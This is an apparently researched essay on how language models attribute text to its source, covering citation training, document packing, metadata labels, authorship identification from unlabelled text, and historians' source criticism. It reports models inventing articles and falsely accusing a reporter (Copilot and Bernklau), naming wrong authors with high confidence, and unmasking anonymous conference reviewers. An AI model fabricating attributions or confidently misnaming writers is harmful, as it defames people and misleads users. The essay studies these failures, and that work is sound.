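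Software limited the model to existing document codes, so the model could choose the wrong document but could not invent one. ChatGPT, by contrast, made up news articles about Jonathan Turley. The researchers scored the code only when the model's answer was correct.

### Five ways to place the code

| Placement of the code | What the model practises | Citing documents from the test half |
|---|---|---|
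| No code | predicting the text | impossible |
| Before the first sentence | predicting the text from the code | poor |
| After the last sentence | predicting the code from the whole document | poor |
| After every sentence | predicting the code from one or more sentences | much better |
| After the last sentence, and the model recalls the rest of the document before citing it | predicting the code from the whole document, then recalling the document from one fact | reasonably good |

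Only the last two methods in the table let the model cite documents it had never practised citing. The codes contain parts of surnames, but the model was not simply matching surnames. When two questions were about people with the same surname, the model's ten most probable codes for one hardly overlapped with those for the other.

The codes also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Khalifa and colleagues found that perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose in every version, even without codes, because BioCite's sentences are so unlike normal writing. It rose most with a code after every sentence, which adds about 80 tokens to a document that averages 57, so more than half of the training text consists of codes. A single code at the start also raised perplexity a lot. Having the model recall the document before citing it raised perplexity much less, and the researchers consider this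 the best compromise, although the model has to generate more text for every citation.

With codes after every sentence, the model also answered more of the test questions correctly, 88.8% compared with 80.9% without codes. Each document mentions several people, so the model could mistakenly give Brown's employer as Johnston's. The score counts that as an error, but it also counts every other kind of wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether the model mixed up fewer people. BioCite also repeats the full name in every sentence, which makes such mix-ups less likely than in a newspaper article.

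### Text given source, and source given text

Let c be a document's code and x its text. When the code comes before the text, training raises p(x | c), the probability of the text given the source. MeCo does the same with web addresses, but leaves the address out of the loss. When the code comes after the text, training raises p(c | x), the probability of the source given the text. A perfect learner could work out p(c | x) from p(x | c) with Bayes' rule, but it would have to compare the text with 100,000 codes. A language model doesn't make that comparison when it answers. It computes the next token in a single pass and depends on associations that training has built in the direction the answer requires, which is the same weakness as the reversal curse described earlier.

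Putting the code at the end gets the direction right, but if a document contains facts f₁ to f₄, the model learns p(c | f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄). A user's question involves only one fact, so the model needs p(c | f₂). *Training LLMs Cite Pretraining* (2025), a retrospective on the project, attributes the failure to the single code becoming linked to the document as a whole and not to its individual facts. Putting a code after every sentence trains the model to predict the code from fewer facts at a time. If the model instead recalls the document first, it uses one fact to retrieve the others and then has all of them available when it predicts the code.

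Even with a code after every sentence, the model could cite well only if it had seen each document's sentences in varied order. The researchers used three versions of every document, each with its sentences shuffled. When they instead copied facts into other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not.

A possible reason is that the model has to work out only the first code in a document from the facts, since it can copy the later ones from the first. In that case only the opening sentence teaches a clear link between a fact and the code. In a document with four sentences, the chance that a particular sentence comes first is 25% with one version. With three versions in random order, the chance that it comes first at least once is

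1 − (3/4)³ = 0.58,

or 58%. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A byline above an article has the same drawback as a code at the start. A note about the writer at the foot of the page does train the model to predict the writer from the text, but only from the whole report. Restoring bylines would therefore probably not be enough for a model to say who reported that Peter Roe struck a colleague. It could still keep the model from mistaking Doe for the attacker, because that only requires recognising her name as the writer's.

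### From invented biographies to real documents

The facts in BioCite all follow the same few sentence patterns. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method also works on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. They added invented documents that the models could not have seen before, bringing the collection to 390 million tokens. The models cited documents by title instead of by code.

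The researchers continued the pretraining of the language model Qwen2.5 in several ways. In the simplest, they put the document's title at the end of each piece of text, and in another they put it after every fact. They also developed a method called active indexing, in which other language models write exercises about the documents. "Forward" exercises name a title and ask about the document's contents. "Backward" exercises ask a question that requires several documents and give an answer that cites a title after each statement.

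The table shows the percentage of correct citations for the 7-billion-parameter version. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the statement. For the other two groups, the cited document had to be the one the question came from.

| Continued pretraining | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
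| Title at the end | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward exercises | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward exercises | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both kinds of exercise | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Repeating the identifier after every fact, which had worked on BioCite, hardly helped on real documents. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to link a title to the exact wording of a passage, but their questions often paraphrased or combined facts.

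A separate test on the invented documents supports this. After more training passes over the same text, the model could name a document's title 74.6% of the time when given the complete document, up from 27.0%. But when it had only a question and its own answer, its success rate fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing raised the two rates to 95.2% and 54.2%, because its exercises had taught the model to use what it had memorised.

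Backward exercises worked better than forward ones on all four kinds of document, which fits the argument about direction. Forward exercises still produced much of the gain in the larger model, so learning to predict text from its source does help with citation. They helped far less in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the share of correct citations to scientific papers was 3.0% with forward exercises and 17.6% with backward ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the backward exercises also looked more like the final test and contained somewhat more text.

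The model cited Wikipedia fairly well without any continued pretraining, partly because a Wikipedia title usually names the article's subject, which the model can guess from the question. The same shortcut would cause misattribution with news. The correct citation for a fact about Tim Cook may well be the Wikipedia article "Tim Cook", but a model that named Peter Roe as the source of Doe's report about him would be confusing the subject of the report with its author.

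The exercises taught the model more than this shortcut. Among the invented documents, an average of 207 other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the correct title did. Even for the questions where the title helped least, 40% of the citations were correct.

Even with the best method, most citations were still wrong. The share of correct citations kept rising as the researchers added exercises, up to the most they tried, 16 times the length of the original text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no such training, answered far more questions correctly than Qwen2.5, but only 23.0% of its Wikipedia citations were correct, and none of its citations for web pages or scientific papers were. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4.1 wasn't limited to titles that exist.

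### Newer ways to trace an answer

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. When a special token precedes the question, the model adds a tag for the dataset after its answer. With five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models chose the right tag about 96% of the time. However, the datasets covered very different subjects, such as medical advice and invented authors, and a small classifier given only the text did slightly better. The task may therefore require little more than recognising the subject.

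The method also worked with 199 separate author tags, but these authors are fictional people whom the questions are about. One question asks which award the crime writer Jaime Vasquez received. The tag identifies the subject of the biography containing the fact, rather than the biography's writer. In Doe's court report, the equivalent tag would name Peter Roe, not Doe. Mo and colleagues added their tags during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, and they leave open whether the method could handle millions of overlapping sources.

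*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea of recalling a document first. The researchers split about 170,000 news articles into three-sentence fragments, attached the article's title to each, and trained a model to recall a relevant fragment, with its title, before answering a question. A version with 8 billion parameters answered 35.1% of the English questions correctly, compared with 26.9% after ordinary continued training and 39.5% for the best system that searched the articles themselves. Xu and colleagues warn that the model sometimes distorts the text it recalls, which makes its sources harder to trace. If it recalled one of Doe's reports with the names mixed up, the fragment would appear to confirm the false accusation.

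A separate program can also look for the source from outside the model. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained one to rank documents by how likely they are to support a model's answer. They tested it with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and added decoys that covered the same topic but lacked the relevant fact. The program put a correct document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best existing search method. This approach doesn't require labels in the model's training text, but it does require access to the documents.

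These methods might not have prevented Copilot's error about Martin Bernklau. A model could misread one of his court reports and falsely accuse him while citing the report correctly. But a reader who opened the article could see his byline and notice the mistake.

### Documents joined in one sequence

Packing can also lead a model to associate a code with the wrong document. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one, normally extends across all the documents in a sequence. In early experiments, Khalifa and colleagues found that this severely hurt attribution. They solved the problem by letting a code's tokens attend only to the document the code belongs to.

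Bylines are especially prone to this problem because they come at the top of an article. If Jane Doe's report is second in a sequence, her name directly follows the end of someone else's article, so the model is trained to predict "Jane Doe" from that text rather than her own. The preceding article is usually random, so this should add noise rather than consistently link Doe to one false story.

Some developers now block attention between documents. The developers of the Korean model *KORMo* (2025) did so after a comparison in which blocking it raised their average benchmark score from 43.38% to 44.48%. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which describes models with up to 100 billion parameters, reports that this consistently improved performance.

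*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) confirms that blocking attention between unrelated documents helps, but found a large benefit from allowing it between related ones when the model trained on the same data repeatedly. If ten of the court reporter Doe's reports were in the same sequence, the model could compare them and infer that she is the reporter, as in the earlier example. Khalifa's solution would still permit this, because it restricts only the codes.

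### Documents cut in two

Packing usually joins all documents end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths, even where a cut splits a document. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, developed an alternative called best-fit packing, which cuts only the documents that are too long for one sequence. It then sorts all the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, starting a new sequence if none does.

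Their example has sequences of 8 tokens and five documents, here called A to E, with 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens.

| Sequence | Joining and cutting | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 8 tokens of A | first 8 tokens of A |
| 2 | last 6 of A, first 2 of B | all of B |
| 3 | last 5 of B, first 3 of C | last 6 of A, all of D |
| 4 | last 2 of C, all of D and E | all of C and E |

Both methods need four sequences, but the first cuts three documents and the second only one. Even for a web collection of about a billion documents, best-fit packing needed only 0.0024% more sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the sorting took about three hours on a single processor thread.

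Ding and colleagues argue that cutting off part of a training document teaches models to make things up. Suppose an article reports an earthquake at 7 a.m. on Monday and ends with a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If the opening is cut, nothing in the remaining text supports those words, but training still rewards the model for predicting them. The model learns to write details that the text doesn't support, and may later do so even when the full text is available.

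They illustrate the second part of this argument with a simple mathematical model. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later token matches it with probability p. Suppose p is 0.9. A learner trained on whole sequences discovers that the first token is special and predicts that the second will match it with probability 0.9. Another learner always has the first token cut off in training. The first token it sees is therefore just another imperfect copy, and two such copies match with probability

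0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

If the second learner is given a complete sequence, it still uses 0.82, so it relies too little on the first token. Its average loss on the next token is 0.505 bits instead of 0.469, about 8% higher. More training data of the same kind would not fix this, but the gap shrinks as later tokens reveal what the first one was.

If the first token stands for a byline, this suggests how missing source information in pretraining could contribute to an error like Copilot's. A model trained on many articles without bylines might pay too little attention to a byline even when a search engine supplies the complete page. Ding and colleagues tested whether models use the text they are given, but they did not test bylines.

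The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in how the documents were packed. The language models had 13 billion parameters and the code models 7 billion. In one test, a passage contradicts a well-known fact and the model has to answer from the passage. Best-fit packing raised the score from 45.6% to 51.0% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, and from 47.1% to 50.0% with 8,192. The smaller gain with longer sequences makes sense because they require fewer cuts to documents.

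The clearest evidence that best-fit packing reduces invention comes from computer code, where software can detect names that a program uses but never defines. The share of programs with this error fell from 9.5% to 4.0% on one set of programming tasks and from 5.1% to 2.4% on another. Results for news summaries were mixed. On one collection, an automatic score for faithfulness to the article rose from 32.8% to 39.6% with the shorter sequences but hardly changed with the longer ones. On a second collection, best-fit packing made no significant difference.

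A first-person passage that has lost the text identifying its speaker is roughly like a program that uses an undefined name. Suppose Doe's report quotes Peter Roe's statement to the court at length, and the text is cut just before the statement.

| Sequence | Text from the report |
|---|---|
| First | By Jane Doe. Peter Roe gave the court his own account of the night. |
| Second | I hit him twice and left him lying in the yard. […] Jane Doe has covered the county courts since 2004. |

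The second sequence contains a confession and only one name, Doe's. The byline and the sentence that introduces Roe are in the first sequence, which the model can't use here. Because Doe's name comes after the confession, training also gives the model practice in predicting her name from the confession.

Such cuts would be common with short sequences. If Doe's report is 800 tokens long and each sequence is 2,048, the chance that a cut falls in the report is about 800/2,048, or 39%. With 8,192-token sequences, it is about 10%. Best-fit packing would keep the report whole in both cases, but it still has to split books and long trial transcripts, and only the first piece of a book includes the title page. A developer could repeat the author's name and role at the top of every piece, much as Xu and colleagues attach the title to every fragment of a news article.

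## Working out the source from unlabelled text

A missing byline does less harm if a model can identify the writer from the text itself. A long-time reader of the *Harbour Gazette* might recognise Jane Doe's reports by their phrasing, and a model that could do the same would lose little when cleaning software deletes her name. Whether a model can do this depends on how much text it is given, how well it has learned the writer's style and possibly whether it was trained on labelled text.

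### Thirty-two artificial sources

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial text so that they would know the source of every example. Each text is a string of meaningless symbols produced by a grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with two or three others. Software starts with a single symbol, replaces it, then replaces every symbol in the result, repeating this for five rounds in total to produce a text of 32 to 243 symbols.

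For each round, the software randomly picks one of two sets of rules. Five such choices give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which stand in for sources such as websites or genres. Like a newspaper's house style, the combination shapes the whole text but isn't stated in it.

The researchers put five label tokens in front of every text, one for each round. For one model, all five tokens were always blank. For the others, the tokens revealed the choice made in the first round, the first three rounds or all five in half of the training texts and were blank in the other half, so every model was trained on some unlabelled text. As in MeCo, predictions of the label did not count towards the loss.

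The researchers then gave all the models the same test with blank labels. They gave each model the beginning of a text, let it write the rest, and checked whether the result followed the grammar. The table shows how often it did.

| Rounds revealed by labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
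| First three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five symbols, the model trained with full labels never completed a text correctly, while the model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. With 25 symbols or more, these two models were about equal, and the models trained with partial labels did slightly better. Full labels brought no clear benefit at any length.

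The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the five choices from a model's internal state, to test whether the model had recognised the source. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than guessing on the models whose labels had revealed three or five rounds, but much better on the model trained without labels. Most of this gap had disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols.

### Why labels could weaken the habit of inferring a source

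Higuchi and colleagues explain these results by dividing prediction into two tasks. If x is the beginning of a text, y is what follows and j is the source, then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) p(y | x, j),

which is the earlier mixture formula applied to a text that the model has partly read. The first factor is the task of working out the source from the beginning. The second is the task of continuing the text once the source is known. A model trained without labels has to learn both tasks from every text. A label gives away the answer to the first task, so labelled texts provide practice only in the second.

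A calculation shows why a longer beginning would make up for the lack of practice. Suppose there are only two possible sources, and each symbol is twice as likely under the true one. A perfect learner's odds on the true source double with every symbol, reaching 2⁵ = 32 to 1 after five. Suppose an unpractised learner picks up only a tenth of this evidence. After five symbols its odds are √2 to 1, or about 1.4 to 1, little better than a guess. After 50 symbols they also reach 32 to 1.

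One result fits this explanation badly. All four models had practically the same loss after five symbols and at every other position the researchers checked, but a model that can't tell the source by then should be worse at predicting the next symbol. The researchers suggest that the labelled models are worse at inferring the source but better at using it, and that these effects cancel out. It would be a strange coincidence if they cancelled so exactly at every position.

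The labelled models may instead have represented the source in a form that simple classifiers can't detect. The grammar check can't distinguish between these explanations, because it pools the rules of all 32 sources and so accepts text that mixes them. The failure on short beginnings is therefore clear, but its cause is less certain.

Experiments on real text have had mixed results. In MAPLE, the model trained with country labels predicted unlabelled articles worse than the model trained without labels, but it had apparently never been trained on unlabelled articles. In the test with 13 *Guardian* writers, models trained with web addresses distinguished the writers better than the standard model did. That test gave the models about 100 tokens of each article, which may have been enough to make up for any lack of training on unlabelled text.

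If the explanation is right, it also applies to bylines. A model that always reads "By Jane Doe" before one of Doe's reports gets little training in recognising her writing without it. Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that reveal more than a model could infer from a typical prompt. Leaving the byline off some copies would also train the model to infer the author from the text, and careless data cleaning probably removes some bylines already.

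### Naming the writer of a single text

Today's best models can often name the writer of a real, unlabelled text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The researchers removed bylines and other direct clues to identity but left in self-citations.

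The largest of their six collections contains 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. The reviews were anonymous, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public. One researcher had access because he had co-chaired the conference's programme, and he ran this part of the study alone. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The figure was 38% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model.

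Success depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. The researchers measured this separately by giving the model only a name and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. For stories and Reddit comments, they also used public measures of how visible the writer was. The table gives Fable's results.

| Kind of text | Writer | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| ICML reviews | familiarity rated 0 | 0% |
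| ICML reviews | familiarity rated 3 | 76% |
| Reddit comments | no earlier posts in that forum in the year measured | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit comments | 201 to 500 posts | 54% |
| Reddit comments | more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 1,000 to 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
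| Short stories and novel excerpts | more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

Memorisation can't explain these results, because the ICML reviews were never public and the Reddit comments and stories appeared after Fable's training data ended in June 2026.

Some of the success comes from knowing who works on what. In a test on 34 recent papers on language technology, Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Self-citation also helps. Among 1,559 published reviews from other fields, Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

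Wording also helps models identify a source. When another model rephrased a set of private reviews while keeping their content, Opus's success rate fell from 41% to about 16%. Fable's explanation for attributing a new story to Joyce Carol Oates was the combination of her fragmentary sentences and her choice of subject.

### Some names must stay attached to texts

A model can work out the source of unlabelled text only if it has learned that a certain way of writing goes with a certain name. It could not learn this if cleaning removed every link between names and texts.

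A model could learn to recognise a famous novelist such as Oates from critics' descriptions of her style, without reading a signed story. Hardly anyone writes about the style of a Reddit user. A username appears beside a comment, as a byline appears above an article, so an extractor can lose it. If Fable can identify who wrote 69% of comments by very active users, it has almost certainly trained on many comments with the usernames still attached. Anthropic doesn't publish its training text, so nobody outside the company can check this.

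Desai and colleagues counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appears near the name of a major machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open training set. These counts had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable recognised the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had written and 0.11 for citations. All three correlations are weak, and Dolma is not Fable's training set. But they suggest that a large body of work helps a model recognise someone mainly when the training text includes the person's name.

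For well-known writers, the link also works from name to text. The researchers gave Opus only a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then showed Opus each comment separately and asked who had written it. Of the 166 users who were very familiar to Opus and whom it had identified from real comments, 74 had at least one imitation correctly attributed to them. Of the 149 users who met neither condition, none did. By contrast, Khalifa's small model could not reliably name a document's code when the code had appeared only at the top of the document in training. Large models may overcome this weakness for names that appeared in many different positions in their training text.

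Cleaning probably does most damage to what models know about obscure writers. Suppose that one copy in five keeps its byline. A columnist with 300 articles online then still has about 60 signed copies, which is plenty to learn from. For someone who has published three articles, the chance that no signed copy remains is

(4/5)³ = 0.51,

or 51%. The same rate of loss therefore hardly affects the columnist but erases about half of the occasional contributors.

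Desai and colleagues did not test this. Obscure writers would be hard to recognise even with complete and accurate bylines, because there is so little of their writing to learn from.

Many of the remaining links are weak rather than absent. In a test of only 19 Reddit users with whom Fable was a little familiar, its success rate rose from 8% to 38% when the researchers let it reason for as long as possible before answering. On 2,000 of the ICML reviews, adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt raised its success rate from 55% to 76%. Fable had evidently learned enough about many of these reviewers to recognise them, but could not name them without the list.

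### Where the wrong guesses go

A model that can't identify the writer may still name someone. Desai and colleagues told the models to give their best answer even when they were unsure. In a sample of 500 published reviews, Fable named someone for 442 and was right about 134, so it credited 308 reviews to the wrong people. When the researchers simply asked who had written the text, it named someone for 294 and was right about 128. Telling it to answer even when unsure therefore produced 142 more false attributions and only 6 more correct ones.

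Fable's stated confidence is a useful sign of whether its answer is right. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek's model had an average stated confidence of 43% but was right about 5% of the time.

In *T5 meets Tybalt*, Hicke and Mimno (2023) fine-tuned T5, a small model by current standards, to identify who wrote English plays from the 1500s and 1600s. They used single speeches, averaging 28 words, from 253 plays by 23 playwrights. The best version named the right playwright about 53% of the time for plays it had partly seen in training and 33% for plays it had not seen.

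It named Thomas Heywood or James Shirley in 25.6% of its wrong guesses. If it had spread its mistakes evenly, any two playwrights would have accounted for about 9%. The more plays a writer had in the collection, the more often it wrongly named him, with a correlation of 0.86. Vocabulary seems to have played a part too. Heywood used a very wide range of words and used the common ones in typical proportions, so almost any speech could be mistaken for his.

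A model doesn't have to be faulty to make such errors. The training text included 30 plays by Shirley and 2 by John Webster. Suppose a speech by Webster is five times as typical of him as it is of Shirley. The odds that Shirley wrote it are still

(30 × 1) to (2 × 5), or 3 to 1.

To get the most answers right, a model should name Shirley, but that answer is wrong for this speech. The real model identified only 9% of Webster's speeches, even from plays it had partly seen.

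By the same logic, if Jane Doe wrote a court report and a model recognised the style of court reporting but not Doe's own, it would credit the report to a better-known court reporter. Doe would lose credit for her work, and the other reporter would be held responsible for an article someone else wrote.

Shakespeare had almost as many plays in the collection as Shirley but attracted fewer wrong guesses than that would predict. Hicke and Mimno think this is because T5 had already learned his work in pretraining. But in each of eight plays he co-wrote, the model attributed more than half of the speeches to Shakespeare and few or none to the other writers. For *The Two Noble Kinsmen*, which he wrote with John Fletcher, it attributed 54% to Shakespeare and 8.5% to Fletcher. An older statistical method attributed no more than 25% of the speeches in any of these plays to Shakespeare.

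The researchers suspect that T5's training data credited the co-written plays to Shakespeare alone. If so, the misattribution came from source information that was present but incomplete. A model could misattribute a news story in the same way if the story's restored byline listed only one of its two authors.

Language models also wrongly guess well-known names when the writers are AI models. Desai and colleagues asked language models which company's model had written each of 2,542 texts. GPT-6.1 Sol answered OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of them, although models from those two companies had written only about 24%. But some of these errors may reflect a real resemblance between models' writing. Fable, which made fewer mistakes than Sol, attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude, and US agencies report that Kimi's developer trained K3 on Claude's output.

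### Inventing the authors of research papers

A model may invent the author of an article that few people have read, even when it has the exact title. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 research papers in eight disciplines and asked for the authors. They used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training text, and confirmed in two open collections of training text that highly cited papers tend to appear more often.

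Their error rate compares the model's list of authors with the real one. If M names appear on both lists, H only on the model's and U only on the real one, then

error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U).

Suppose Doe and Roe wrote a paper and the model answers "Doe and Smith". The model has one name right, one wrong and one missing, so the error rate is two out of three, or 67%. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all had average error rates above 98%. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the average was 36% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

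The models also tended to list too many authors. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. The prompt offered no way to decline, so the study probably overstates how often a chatbot would volunteer false authors. None of the three models is among the strongest now available. They also saw only the title and year, so they couldn't use the paper's writing to identify its author.

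GPT-4o did much better when given four lists of authors to choose from. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has mostly stored the authors' names but fails to retrieve them. Fable similarly did better when given a list of reviewers.

The conclusion is only partly convincing, because a model could choose the right list from the names associated with a topic. To make this harder, the researchers replaced an author with someone who had worked with the first author. The score fell but stayed far above chance. The model seems to retain some information about who wrote even a rarely cited paper, though it is too weak to produce the names on request.

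### Guessing what kind of person wrote a text

When a model doesn't know the individual writer, it can still infer what kind of person they are, but it may rely on stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) uses three handwritten answers, by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The boy's answer is the most formal and cautious, while the man's is mostly about ice hockey tickets.

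Six models had to match the answers to the writers. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the Fable model that did best on the ICML reviews, got 94% of the matches right. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as random guessing, but reported average confidence between 73% and 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults 90% of the time. When the models didn't have the three descriptions to choose from, none of them estimated the boy's age to within about three years more than a third of the time.

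Accurate information about the source made the best model, Fable 5, perform worse. Its success rate fell from 94% to 69% when Lee added that the answers came from "a community-college biology final". Describing them as a written survey had no such effect. The college label is usually informative, but most people at a community college are adults, so it probably made the model less likely to guess that this writer was 17.

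Three answers are far too few to show how often such errors occur. Lee also chose answers that contradict the stereotypes and did not test people on the same task. The experiment does show that a model can infer something about a person from a style and be confidently wrong. Copilot had to make a similar inference about Martin Bernklau, though presumably from the subjects of his articles rather than their style.

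### Naming the writer and knowing who did what

These studies test only whether a model can tell who wrote a text or what kind of person the writer is. A model can answer correctly without understanding the writer's role, so none of the studies tests whether it can distinguish the writer from the people in the text.

Suppose Jane Doe's name appears near a hundred crime stories in the training text. A researcher shows the model a new court report without a byline and asks who wrote it. The model answers "Jane Doe", and the researcher marks the answer correct. The model may have learned that Doe reports on crime, or it may have learned only that her name appears near crime stories. It would give the same answer in either case. If a user later asked who Jane Doe is, a model that had learned she reports on crime would describe a reporter, but one that had learned only the association might describe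 a criminal.

The successes with ICML reviewers can't rule this out, because the reviewers are themselves machine-learning researchers. A model that assumed writers match the subject matter of their texts would describe these reviewers correctly, but it would also mistake a court reporter for a defendant.

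## How historians separate the writer of a record from the people in it

Historians who use one person's record of another, such as a trial report or a chronicle, also risk confusing the writer with the people in the text. During the nineteenth century, historians developed source criticism, a procedure for establishing who made a source, when, how and why, and therefore what it can prove.

The German historian Leopold von Ranke gave the best-known early demonstration. His first book, published in 1824, came with an essay on the most widely trusted writers on the history of Europe around 1500. One was Francesco Guicciardini, who had lived through the wars he described in his *History of Italy*. Ranke compared the book with earlier histories and concluded that Guicciardini had copied much of it from them and had given people speeches they never made. Scholars who later studied Guicciardini's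 papers judged him less harshly, but they kept Ranke's habit of asking where each passage came from.

Langlois and Seignobos (1898) set out the method in a manual, *Introduction to the Study of History*. They start from the fact that historians almost never see the events they study. Someone else saw the event, interpreted it and wrote it down, and other people copied the account. The historian has only the last copy and must reason back through each of these steps to the event. In external criticism, the historian examines the document to determine who made it, where and when, and what its maker copied. In internal criticism, the historian examines its contents to determine what the writer meant, whether they believed it, and whether they were in a position to know.

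### Tracing a document to its maker

Historians first repair the text. Most ancient originals are lost, and the surviving manuscripts are copies of copies. A historian who trusts a damaged copy may attribute to the author something a copyist added. These additions are often accidental. A reader writes a comment in the margin, and the next copyist mistakes it for part of the text and moves it into a sentence, so its position no longer marks it as someone else's. A text extractor does the same kind of damage when it runs "By Jane Doe" into the headline.

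Next, the historian tries to find out who wrote the record, where and when. A signature or title page is only a starting point, because it can be wrong. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered the French mathematician Michel Chasles letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were real. Medieval scribes credited one Latin poem, *Philomena*, to four different men, and Langlois and Seignobos doubt that any of them wrote it.

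If the label is missing or suspect, the historian examines the handwriting, the vocabulary, the stock phrases and the events the writer mentions. The latest of those events gives the earliest possible date for the text. Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so he can't have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting. This is the same task as identifying the source of unlabelled text, and historians also get it wrong. The French Jesuit Jean Hardouin became convinced that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace.

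Langlois and Seignobos call a document "good for nothing" if its author, place and date all cannot be recovered. Their rule is about proving facts. A good deal of web text would fail it, but a language model can still learn spelling, grammar and ways of arguing from that text. The rule applies once the model repeats a claim from the text as true.

External criticism also asks what the writer copied. Einhard, who wrote about Charlemagne in the ninth century, took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages are no evidence about the ninth century at all. Copying also creates false agreement. Suppose that a chronicler is four times as likely to report a battle if it took place as if it didn't. Three independent reports then multiply the odds that it took place by

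4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

If two of the chroniclers copied the third, the odds rise only fourfold. Historians detect copying mainly from shared wording and mistakes, since independent writers seldom make the same mistake in the same place.

Web addresses can hide the fact that several documents share one source. When fifty newspapers print the same news agency report, each copy has a different address. A model trained with those addresses might treat the copies as fifty separate confirmations. A historian would find the agency's name more useful than all the addresses together, because it shows that the copies have the same source.

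### Criticising one statement at a time

A document can be authentic, meaning that its origin is certain, and still be full of errors. Langlois and Seignobos therefore object to sorting authors into trustworthy and untrustworthy and then believing everything the trustworthy ones wrote. A label that marks a whole website as reliable encourages the same practice. Their rule is to break a document into separate statements and examine each one. A record of a sale, for instance, contains a date, a place, a seller, a buyer, an object and a price, and the clerk may have got any of them wrong.

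The sentence "Peter Roe struck a colleague twice during a night shift, the court heard" contains five claims: that somebody struck a colleague, that this person was Roe, that there were two blows, that it happened at night, and that a court heard all this. Doe sat in the courtroom, so she witnessed the last of these herself, but she depends on people who spoke there for the rest.

Most statements in most documents are second-hand in this way. Even a general who describes his own battle is largely repeating what his officers told him. Langlois and Seignobos call the writer of such a statement "a mere agent of transmission" and consider its true author to be whoever supplied the information. The historian has to trace the statement back from one informant to the next, and usually can't trace it as far as anyone who saw the event. So every sentence of an article can have a different author in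 this sense, even when one reporter wrote them all.

The historian then asks what could have distorted the statement. A writer may want to gain something, to flatter a group or to tell a better story. Official forms also distort statements, because the rules require a clerk to record that everything went as it should. A signature on the minutes shows that the signer approved them but doesn't prove that the signer attended the meeting. Answers given under questioning need special care, since "every question suggests its own answer, or at least its form".

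Langlois and Seignobos warn that the precise details in a story are "very easy to transfer from one person, country, or time to another", though readers tend to trust them because they assume nobody would make such things up. Copilot apparently transferred details from the people in Martin Bernklau's court reports to Bernklau himself.

### The clerk, the inquisitor and the suspect

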